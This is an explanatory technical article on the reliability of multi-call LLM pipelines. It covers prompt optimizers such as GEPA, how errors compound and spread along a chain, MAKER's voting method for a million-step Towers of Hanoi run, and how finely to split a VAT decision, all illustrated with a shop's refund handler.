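Both methods guarantee only the form of a reply, so a wrong verdict on the cracked kettle would still fit the schema. A narrower type can exclude some wrong values, and BAML lets developers add assertions that relate fields, such as a check that a person's age matches their year of birth. The shop could require the refund to equal the price in the order record, which would catch a wrong amount but not a mistake in applying the returns policy.

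### Searching for better wording

A developer who has a signature, example inputs and a way to score the outputs can leave the wording of a prompt to a search program. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) describes several such optimizers. APE and OPRO have a model propose instructions and search these for good ones. EvoPrompt uses an evolutionary algorithm, and TextGrad passes written criticism back through a chain of calls, much as neural network training passes back numerical corrections. MIPROv2, which is part of DSPy, looks for the best combination of instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model of earlier results to decide what to try next.

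GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, makes more use of written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem as finding the prompts Π that maximise

E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ]

with at most B runs of the program. Φ is the whole chain, x an input, m the material for judging the result (such as the correct answer), and μ a score between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change. GEPA first sets aside some of the examples for comparing candidates, where a candidate is a complete set of prompts for the chain. It scores the original prompts on those examples and then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

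1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to change.
2. Run the chain on a few of the other examples. Record what went into and came out of each call, the score, and feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or the criterion that the output failed.
3. Show all this to a model and have it rewrite the chosen prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same few examples. If it does better than its parent, add it to the pool and score it on all the examples set aside for comparison.

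At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score. For the refund handler, the feedback might be "the customer had the kettle for 28 days, but the reply counted from the order date". GEPA might then rewrite the third prompt with an instruction to count from the delivery date.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA picks a candidate in step 1. An obvious approach is to keep improving whichever candidate has the best average, but the search can then get stuck. GEPA considers every candidate that is best on at least one example, unless another candidate does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. It chooses among them at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. Suppose three versions of the shop's prompts have these scores:

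| Version | Damaged goods | Late return | Missing parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

A search that always picked the candidate with the best average would try to improve only B. GEPA would pick A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time, and never C. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, while always picking the best candidate gave 6.1.

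Agrawal and colleagues evaluated GEPA on six tasks: questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims against retrieved documents, following precise instructions, delegating work to another model without revealing private information, and two sets of mathematics problems. They compared it with other prompt optimizers and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights. The average scores were:

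| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| Trace | not tested | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, although GRPO did better on the AIME problems. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. The new prompts give detailed instructions. In the HotpotQA program, for example, one call writes a second search query after the program has read a first document. The original prompt for that call was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is about a page long and includes advice such as searching for the album when the first document covers only the song.

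The results are less impressive elsewhere. Lemos and colleagues applied DSPy's optimizers to five tasks typical of production use in a company. For a prompt that writes data-analysis code, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90% with MIPROv2's new instruction, but fell to 83% when they put the instruction into DSPy's full prompt format. A prompt that decides which agent should speak next improved from 85.7% to 90.5%, which is one more correct choice on a test set of 21 conversations. The optimized prompt did not help a cheaper model. Their most striking gain was in detecting contradictions inside prompts, which they tested on 13 examples. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 64%, and to 76.9% after they added constraints by hand.

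Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA with two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek improved mainly because the scoring program could read more of its final answers, and less because its mathematics got better. On HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had seen gains of 20 points or more, GEPA did not help either model, and for Qwen it returned the original prompt. The two results don't directly conflict, because Agrawal and colleagues optimized a chain that had to find the documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied them with each question, which left less for a better prompt to fix.

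### Gains that disappear on new cases

An optimizer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score, and some prompts score well by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how much apparent improvement luck alone would produce. If an optimizer compares k equally good candidates on n examples, and σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between a candidate and the original, the winner will appear better by roughly

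(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

They also tested SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a page of advice placed in front of the prompt. In one run it made 20 comparisons on 50 mathematics problems with σ = 0.24, so luck alone could account for about 8.3 points. The winner led by 6 points, and its lead shrank to 0.4 on new problems. The formula is only a rough guide because successive candidates resemble one another, but it shows why a developer with 50 stored complaints should not put much trust in a five-point gain.

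A prompt can also absorb details of the examples it was optimized on. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which tested agents on command-line tasks, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons about named tasks, and the first-round prompt did not transfer well to new tasks. *MAGE* (2026) found that GEPA overfitted with 30 training examples, because a cluster of similar failures could push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt that had the model reason step by step scored 70%, better than every optimizer of this kind in the comparison.

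Developers can detect such overfitting only with examples that the optimizer never saw and that differ enough from the ones it did see. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) therefore assigned all questions from the same source article to the same set, with 24 questions for training, 24 for choosing between candidates and 500 for the final test. The shop could keep all complaints about one faulty batch of kettles in one set, so that a prompt could not score well in the test just by containing a rule about that batch.

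New examples do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Lemos and colleagues twice optimized a prompt for spotting faulty code, using a different score each time. Optimizing for recall, the share of faulty programs that the model caught, produced a prompt with 70% accuracy, while optimizing for correct verdicts produced one with 82%. The original prompt already had perfect recall, but it raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was only 64%. If the shop scored its third prompt only on the share of ineligible claims it rejected, an optimizer could reach 100% with a prompt that rejected every claim.

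## How does an error in one call affect the rest of the chain?

Suppose each of the shop's five calls gives a correct result 98% of the time. The refund handler as a whole will probably do worse, because each call works from what the earlier ones produced. The usual estimate of its success rate is the product of the individual rates, which is a reasonable first guess for five calls but can be badly wrong for a hundred.

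### Multiplying the success rates

A call's per-step success rate is the probability that it gives a correct result when its input is correct. If a chain of n calls succeeds only when every call does, and the calls fail independently of each other, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For the refund handler this gives 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so roughly one complaint in ten goes wrong somewhere. Longer chains need much more reliable calls. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the success rate of a 100-step chain as 36.6% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 90.5% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

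Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of about 69 steps has an even chance of success. At 99.9%, a chain of about 693 steps has the same chance, so a small gain in the reliability of each call allows a much longer chain. Sinha and colleagues state that this calculation assumes that the success rate stays the same whatever happened in earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

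Multiplying the calls' accuracies would be safe if developers measured each call only on complaints that all the earlier calls had handled correctly. But they tend to test each call separately and average its results. Complaints that are clear enough for the first call to classify are probably also easier for the second call to read, so the average understates the second call's accuracy on them.

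### Hard inputs and hard steps

Suppose that nine complaints in ten are so simple that no call fails on them, and that each call succeeds 80% of the time on the tenth. The average success rate per call is still 98%, but the five-call chain now succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8⁵ of complaints, or 93%, instead of the 90% given by the formula. A 100-call chain would succeed on 90% of complaints, instead of 13%.

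*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined tests of AI agents by the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. A constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make success fall more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord later gave up the constant-rate hypothesis, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

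Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot reveal whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, the same curve of success rate against task length can appear even when the risk rises during every task. Tasks do seem to differ a good deal. In an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs of one agent on one METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected from independent runs. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

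*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product formula on 19 models. Each model attempted chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, such as renewing an expired access token and then fetching a reading, and also attempted each subtask separately. For two subtasks, the formula was almost exactly right. For 20, it predicted a success rate of 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. Both figures exclude two scenarios whose full chain no model completed. With those included, the models achieved 60.9%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked the final subtask and the earlier results it depended on, but not every step in between. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a scenario tends to succeed at the later ones.

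When errors are concentrated in a few steps, a chain succeeds less often than its average success rate per call suggests. In *LEAD* (2026), models solving a puzzle called Checkers Jumping made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. If 99 calls never fail and one fails half the time, the average success rate is 99.5%. If every call had that rate, the chain would succeed 61% of the time (0.995 to the hundredth power), but it actually succeeds only 50% of the time. Repeating the call and taking a vote doesn't help much on such steps, because the model tends to make the same error each time.

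### Errors that later calls correct or spread

If the second call returns order number 48231 instead of 48213, the effect depends on the later steps. The code can stop if the database contains no such order. But if 48231 is another customer's order for a toaster, the third call receives that record along with a message about a kettle. This input contains enough information to detect the mistake, but the call may still classify the claim as eligible.

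Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*. They gave agents short office tasks, such as adding a note to a customer's account and then emailing its owner, and planted a wrong account or record in the history before the first step. The table shows the results of 1,280 runs with eight models.

| Safeguard | Actions on the wrong record | Unnecessary requests for clarification | Tasks done correctly |
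|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Code keeps the first record for all later steps | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| A second model call rereads the original request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

Keeping the first record made things three times worse because that record was wrong. The safeguard is still sensible when the first record is right. Without planted errors, agents that began with the right record later switched to a wrong one in 18% of tasks, and keeping the first record prevented this. Rereading the request cut wrong actions by 79%, but the agents then asked so many needless questions that they completed slightly fewer tasks. A shop might accept that tradeoff for payments, where a wrong action does more harm than a delay.

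Later calls often fail to act on evidence of an earlier error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents pass work to each other. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often chains correct themselves.

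One error can also make the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error in 8.9% of reasoning steps that followed a wrong step, but in only 3.1% of those that followed a correct one. Harder problems alone could produce this pattern. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by having models keep a running total over many turns and inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they updated the total correctly. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it in other models. The refund handler builds a fresh prompt for each call, so this problem should affect it less, although a wrong order number in a slot still does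 harm.

An error can also change which calls run. If the first call mislabels a complaint, the other four never process it, so their success rates don't affect the result.

### QUIVER: measuring how differences spread

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) offer a way to measure both how far a change in one output spreads and whether it alters the path. They run a chain several times on the same input, record the output of every call and compare the runs in pairs, without using a model to grade the outputs. The distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is the relative difference. For text, it is a difference in meaning calculated from embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers. The distance dᵢ between two outputs of call i is a weighted average of the distances between their fields.

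The sensitivity of call j to an earlier call i is then

σᵢⱼ = E[ dⱼ / dᵢ ]

The average covers pairs of runs in which i's outputs differ noticeably while j's other inputs are held equal. A connection amplifies differences when σ is above 1 and reduces them when σ is below 1. The sensitivity matrix holds σ for every direct connection, and multiplying the values along a path estimates how much an early call affects a distant one.

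Averaging the ratios can be misleading. Suppose two runs of the shop's third call reach the same verdict with slightly different reasons, so their outputs are 0.05 apart, and the fourth call chooses the same action both times. The ratio is 0. In another pair of runs, the verdict flips, a distance of 0.7, and the action changes from payment to refusal, a distance of 1, so the ratio is 1.43. With an average of 0.71, the connection would be classed as absorbing, although a change in the third call's output sometimes turns a payment into a refusal. Nilayam and Nayak therefore recommend looking at all the ratios. They also calculate how much more often j's output changes when i's output has changed than when it hasn't, which they call occurrence-lift.

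To compare whole runs, they use three kinds of divergence:

- D_iter adds up the differences in how many times each call ran.
- D_shape counts the rounds of a loop in which the two runs took different actions. Without a loop, it is 1 if any branching decision differed and 0 otherwise.
- D_output is a weighted sum of the distances between the calls' outputs.

The bifurcation threshold β of a call is the smallest change in its output that alters the execution path, making D_shape greater than 0.

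Nilayam and Nayak applied these measures to two business chatbots in production, which they call System P and System Q, and to a public DSPy program that answers HotpotQA questions in a fixed sequence of steps.

| Chain | Pairs of runs | Pairs that took different paths | Highest σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 1,500 | 12.9% | 1.13 |
| System Q | 24,693 | 25.1% | 9.02 |
| Public DSPy program | 1,500 | 0% | 3.23 |

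These differences arose even at temperature zero. The public program has no branches, so only its outputs could vary. In System P, the most sensitive connection ran from a call that rewords the user's question to the search for documents. Most differences shrank there, but a minority grew, some by a factor of about seven. Multiplying the sensitivities along System P's paths gave values within about 4% of the measured effects.

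When the experimenters swapped the rewording prompt in System P for other versions, 37.5% of pairs took different paths, up from 12.9%. Part of the rise is probably due to their choosing inputs close to a branching decision for this test. They estimated the threshold for the rewording call at about 0.25, but they tested few changes smaller than 0.4, so the threshold could be lower.

The measurements also led to a change in System Q. The output of a step that reordered search results varied far more between identical requests than the output of any other step, though the call that wrote the answer removed most of this variation. Nilayam and Nayak report that answers improved and became more consistent when the developers tried removing the step, but they give no figures.

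QUIVER measures differences between runs, which are not always errors, and it cannot detect a mistake that a call makes every time. A connection that absorbs differences may be correcting mistakes or ignoring useful information. The sensitivities also apply only to the current setup. When the search method in the public program was changed, three of the ten values Nilayam and Nayak calculated crossed from one side of 1 to the other. Most of the measurements come from ordinary runs, but finding the threshold for a deliberate change requires injecting changes, which may not resemble those that occur in use.

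### REPA: predicting the effect of a planted error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, plant errors and predict how far they will travel. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs a workflow twice on the same question, once with the planted error and once without. A model acting as observer then scores how much the two versions of each input and output differ, from 0 to 1, in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task. For each call, REPA fits two equations:

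x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here f lists the differences that reach the call from the planted error and from the outputs of earlier calls. The matrix A combines them into a difference in the call's input, x_in, and the matrix M converts that into a difference in its output, x_out. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices from one set of questions. On new questions, they measure only the difference where the error enters, then use each call's predicted output difference to predict the next call's. They treat each round of a feedback loop as a separate call.

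With one kind of error instead of four, A and M are single numbers. Suppose a planted error changes the output of the shop's second call by 0.5. If the third call has A = 0.8 and M = 0.5, its output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the fourth has A = 1 and M = 1.5, its output changes by 0.2 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.3. Where several paths lead to the same call, the model adds their contributions.

Yu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA questions with three Qwen models, of 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, and six workflows: a sequence, parallel answers followed by a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback, and a mesh. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the planted difference and ignores the steps between. REPA was much better at ranking the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final output. Its rank correlation with the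 measured order averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 for direct regression.

Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the planted factual error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. By this measure, the shop should worry more about an outdated policy that goes into several prompts than about an error in one of them.

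Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to the chosen one, and was clearly more accurate only with the 14-billion-parameter model. They did not test giving the documents to a randomly chosen agent, so the 19 points include the benefit of retrieval itself as well as any benefit from choosing the right agent. In a separate repair test, they disabled some agents, which lowered accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the prompt of one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32% and higher than restoring the prompt of a randomly chosen agent.

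To test whether the predictions hold in other subjects, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions. It covers seven subjects, from the Roman Empire to blockchain, and three existing collections of questions that require several documents. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error was 0.29. For photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82), but its estimates of the size of the effect were off by 0.39 on average.

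The prediction results depend heavily on the observer, the model that produced both the scores REPA learned from and the scores used to test it. That model can make mistakes, and its instructions named the planted error and told it to ignore the error, which could have influenced the scores. Yu and colleagues later checked candidate observers against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they used a different scoring procedure and acknowledge that the check does not validate the earlier measurements. The planted errors were small, fluent edits, such as a changed date, and mistakes that models make on their own may spread differently. All the agents ran on Qwen models. Even if the estimates hold elsewhere, the shop could use them mainly to decide which calls to protect. It could not use them to tell whether a particular complaint had gone wrong, because REPA needs a second run without the error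 for comparison.

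## When do smaller steps and voting make a long chain reliable?

If each call in a chain succeeds 99% of the time and any error is fatal, the chain will almost certainly fail within a thousand calls. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin completed a chain of more than a million dependent steps without an error, using a small, cheap model (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Their system, MAKER, gives each call one tiny step and repeats the call until one answer is clearly ahead in votes.

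### One move per call

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier experimenters had asked reasoning models for the whole list of moves at once. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost never with many more disks.

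In MAKER, each model call produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies both into the next prompt. The prompt therefore stays short no matter how many moves came before. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

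The second part of MAKER is a vote. The program sends the same prompt several times, counts identical answers, and accepts the first answer that leads every other by k votes. The third part is a filter, which discards replies that are too long or malformed and samples new ones.

### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose that a reply is right with probability p and that all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for the vote. Any sequence of votes that elects the right answer contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that elects the wrong answer, and the original is more likely than the swapped one by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

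1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If the errors at different steps are independent, the probability of getting all s steps right is

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For p = 0.99 and the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
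| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 when k is 4, and the total number of calls for a given reliability grows in proportion to s × ln(s).

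The cost rises when each call produces several steps, because two replies then count as the same answer only if they match on every step. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that with m steps per call, the cost is multiplied by 1 / pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99 and with k unchanged, 10 steps per call would add only 9% to the cost, while 100 steps would make it 2.7 times as high and 1,000 steps about 23,000 times, since hardly any reply would get all 1,000 steps right. They assume that a model is as accurate in a long reply as in a short one, which may make long replies look cheaper than they are. They also leave out the cost of reading the prompt again for each call, which makes short replies look cheaper than they are.

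### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got single steps wrong, which was easy because the strategy determines the right move in every position. The error rates hardly changed as they added disks. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, because it had the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models. About one in a thousand of its shorter replies was wrong. At that rate, the formula gives about a 35% chance of finishing with k = 2 and more than 99% with k = 3. They wanted at least 95%, so they set k to 3. They limited replies to 750 tokens and generated the first vote on each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1.

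The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One success is weak evidence that the chance of success was as high as 95%, but the number of undecided steps also fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicted. A simpler rule that accepted the first answer to get three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

The filter mattered more than its effect on the average error rate suggests. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Such replies were too rare to change the average much, but they tended to recur on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when the program accepted long replies, especially if it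 also repaired malformed ones. Tools such as BAML repair malformed replies to recover their answers, but here a malformed reply was often a sign that the reasoning was wrong too.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. Each run produced only about ten errors, and no step was wrong in both, which shows that most errors did not fall on the same few steps. But the sample covered less than 1% of the task, and a single step that the model usually got wrong could have ruined the full run.

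Step 10,241 came closest to failing, needing 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so their votes were divided between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the experimenters drew more samples afterwards. They found no apparent reason why this position was harder than the others.

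### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose the model counts the 30 days for the unused kettle from the delivery date, as the shop intended, in only 40% of its replies, and from the order date in the rest. Requiring a lead of three votes would reduce the chance of a correct judgement from 40% to 23%, and a lead of four would reduce it to 16%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit a "modal ceiling". As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of inputs on which the right answer is the most common. On all other inputs, more votes make a wrong result more likely.

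The benefit of voting therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose for simplicity that the shop could vote on all five calls of the refund handler, each of which succeeds 98% of the time on average, and that it required a lead of two votes:

- If every complaint is equally difficult, voting raises the chain's success rate from 90% to 99.8%.
- If nine complaints in ten are trivial and each call succeeds 80% of the time on the tenth, voting raises it from 93% to 97%.
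- If each call is always wrong on a different 2% of complaints, voting leaves it at 90%.

Measuring the correlation between the errors of repeated calls does not fully settle whether voting can make a long chain reliable. Anchan and Sen (2026) show in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that if a call fails 5.5% of the time and the errors of two samples have a correlation of 0.12, the error rate left after a great many votes could be as high as 3.1% or as low as zero. A chain of a million steps would need an error rate below about one in a million per step.

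*LEAD* tested MAKER's kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which models fail on a few hard moves. The player swaps two blocks of checkers on a one-dimensional board. With 11 checkers in each block (143 moves), requiring a lead of three votes raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 checkers in each block (168 moves), it raised the rate from 0 to only 16%. On the hard moves, the model had to copy a long row of identical checkers and tended to leave one out or add one. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because each has its own number.

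Giving the model a longer task solved some of these hard moves. GPT-5.2 got one of them right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. In the method *LEAD* proposes, the program accepts a move if all samples agree. If they disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The program discards continuations that contradict moves already made and uses the rest to vote on the next move. With this method, o4-mini solved the 12-checker puzzle 56% of the time, using more than four times as many tokens as plain voting. The method can still fail when every sample agrees on the same wrong move. With 17 checkers in each block, all 17 of GPT-5.2's samples agreed on a wrong move so often that the experimenters had to use 70 samples.

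Shared errors also occur in tasks that are more like business software. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-9B planned sequences of tool calls. On 25 tasks, a wrong plan won the vote even though the model had also produced a correct one. The same wrong plan won again on 24 of those tasks in an independent run. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested voting on judgements about legal documents, which resemble the shop's eligibility check. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models. Varying the requests helped slightly on a first set of 30 judgements, but not consistently on another 93.

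*Model Capability Dominates* offers a rough way to express the loss. If the average correlation between the errors of two samples is ρ, then N votes are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) then tried to reduce the correlation by giving each sample a different strategy for solving mathematics problems, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not help. Changes to the prompts moved the score by at most about 2 points, whereas replacing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it by 8.

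Voting across different models works better when the models fail on different inputs, as they mostly did in Checkers Jumping. But different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

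*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning made them wrong less often, but the errors that remained were more likely to be the same in every sample, and voting can't correct an error that every sample shares. None of seven methods for weighting votes by the model's confidence significantly improved on a plain majority in any of 280 comparisons.

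### What the puzzle made easy

MAKER also had advantages that few business tasks offer. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, which a short ordinary program could also have done. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test execution separately from planning. In a smaller experiment, they had gpt-4.1-mini plan as well as execute. It split multiplication problems into simpler ones, voted on how to split them, solved the parts and combined the results. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This is promising, but multiplication still has exact answers that a program can compare.

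In the refund handler, the program could count votes for the four permitted actions by comparing the answers literally. It could do the same with the third call's "eligible" field if it ignored the sentence giving the reason. Literal comparison would not work for the apology, because two good apologies rarely have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but that would add another call that can be wrong.

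The puzzle's state is also short and complete. Twenty numbers on three pegs contain everything the next call needs. In most tasks, one call hands the next a summary that may omit something. Anchan and Sen measure this loss as h, which for small values is roughly the probability that a handoff causes a failure. However good the voting is, a chain of s single-step calls can then succeed with probability at most

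e^(−(s − 1) × h)

For a million steps, h would have to be around one in a million or less.

Small steps can still pay off when handoffs are imperfect, because accuracy also falls as a conversation gets longer. Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions reversed or released earlier amounts that they identified only by number. In one version, the model worked through the whole ledger in a single conversation. In the other, it wrote a note after every five transactions and continued from the note in a new conversation. The final balance was correct this often:

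| Transactions | One conversation | New conversation every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the prompt had fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% when it had more than 36,000. Splitting the work avoided most of this increase, but even then the model balanced only one in ten of the longest ledgers.

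Anchan and Sen also derive how many steps to put into each conversation. If every additional step in a conversation raises the risk of failure on later steps by a, the best number for a long task is about

√(2h / a)

With the measured h of 0.036 and a of about 0.0032, the formula gives 4.8 transactions, close to the five chosen beforehand. The estimate of h is very uncertain, so the agreement may be partly luck. The formula still explains why one step per call suited the Towers of Hanoi, where a handoff loses nothing, and why one step may be too little elsewhere. The refund handler avoids much of the loss at handoffs by putting the customer's original message into the later prompts instead of a summary.

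### How finely to divide a business decision

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested step size on a task closer to the refund handler, working out the value-added tax on a sale, often between countries. The task had five fixed decisions: what kind of goods or services the sale involves, which country's rules apply, the tax rate, whether an exemption applies, and whether the seller or the customer has to account for the tax. Santos kept the decisions, tools, output schemas and checks the same and divided the decisions among one, two, three or five workers. Each worker was the model claude-haiku-4-5 with its own prompt and access to only the information it needed. Each arrangement handled 40 synthetic cases five times, without voting.

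| Workers | Correct results | Average tokens per case | Correct results after a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 11,317 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 14,590 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 13,591 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 15,845 | 31% |

Two or three workers did best, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Their 6-point lead over five workers could be due to chance, and none of the four main comparisons Santos specified in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Santos estimates a conclusive study would need about 90 cases.

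Dividing the work changed where attempts first went wrong. With one worker, 23 of the 56 failed attempts at the full range of 200 runs first went wrong when the model chose the country. With five workers, 6 of the 46 failed attempts first went wrong there, and 39 did at the last decision, where a worker had to reconcile four records that others had written. The shop's fourth call has a similar job, because it must choose an action from a judgement that another call made.

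Santos also interrupted a worker in each run to see whether the system would recover. Most arrangements did about as well as before. The single worker improved from 72% to 88% but used almost three times as many tokens. Santos attributes the improvement to the system making extra attempts at the whole task and keeping one that passed the checks. That explanation is incomplete, because every wrong result from the single worker in the uninterrupted runs had passed the same checks.

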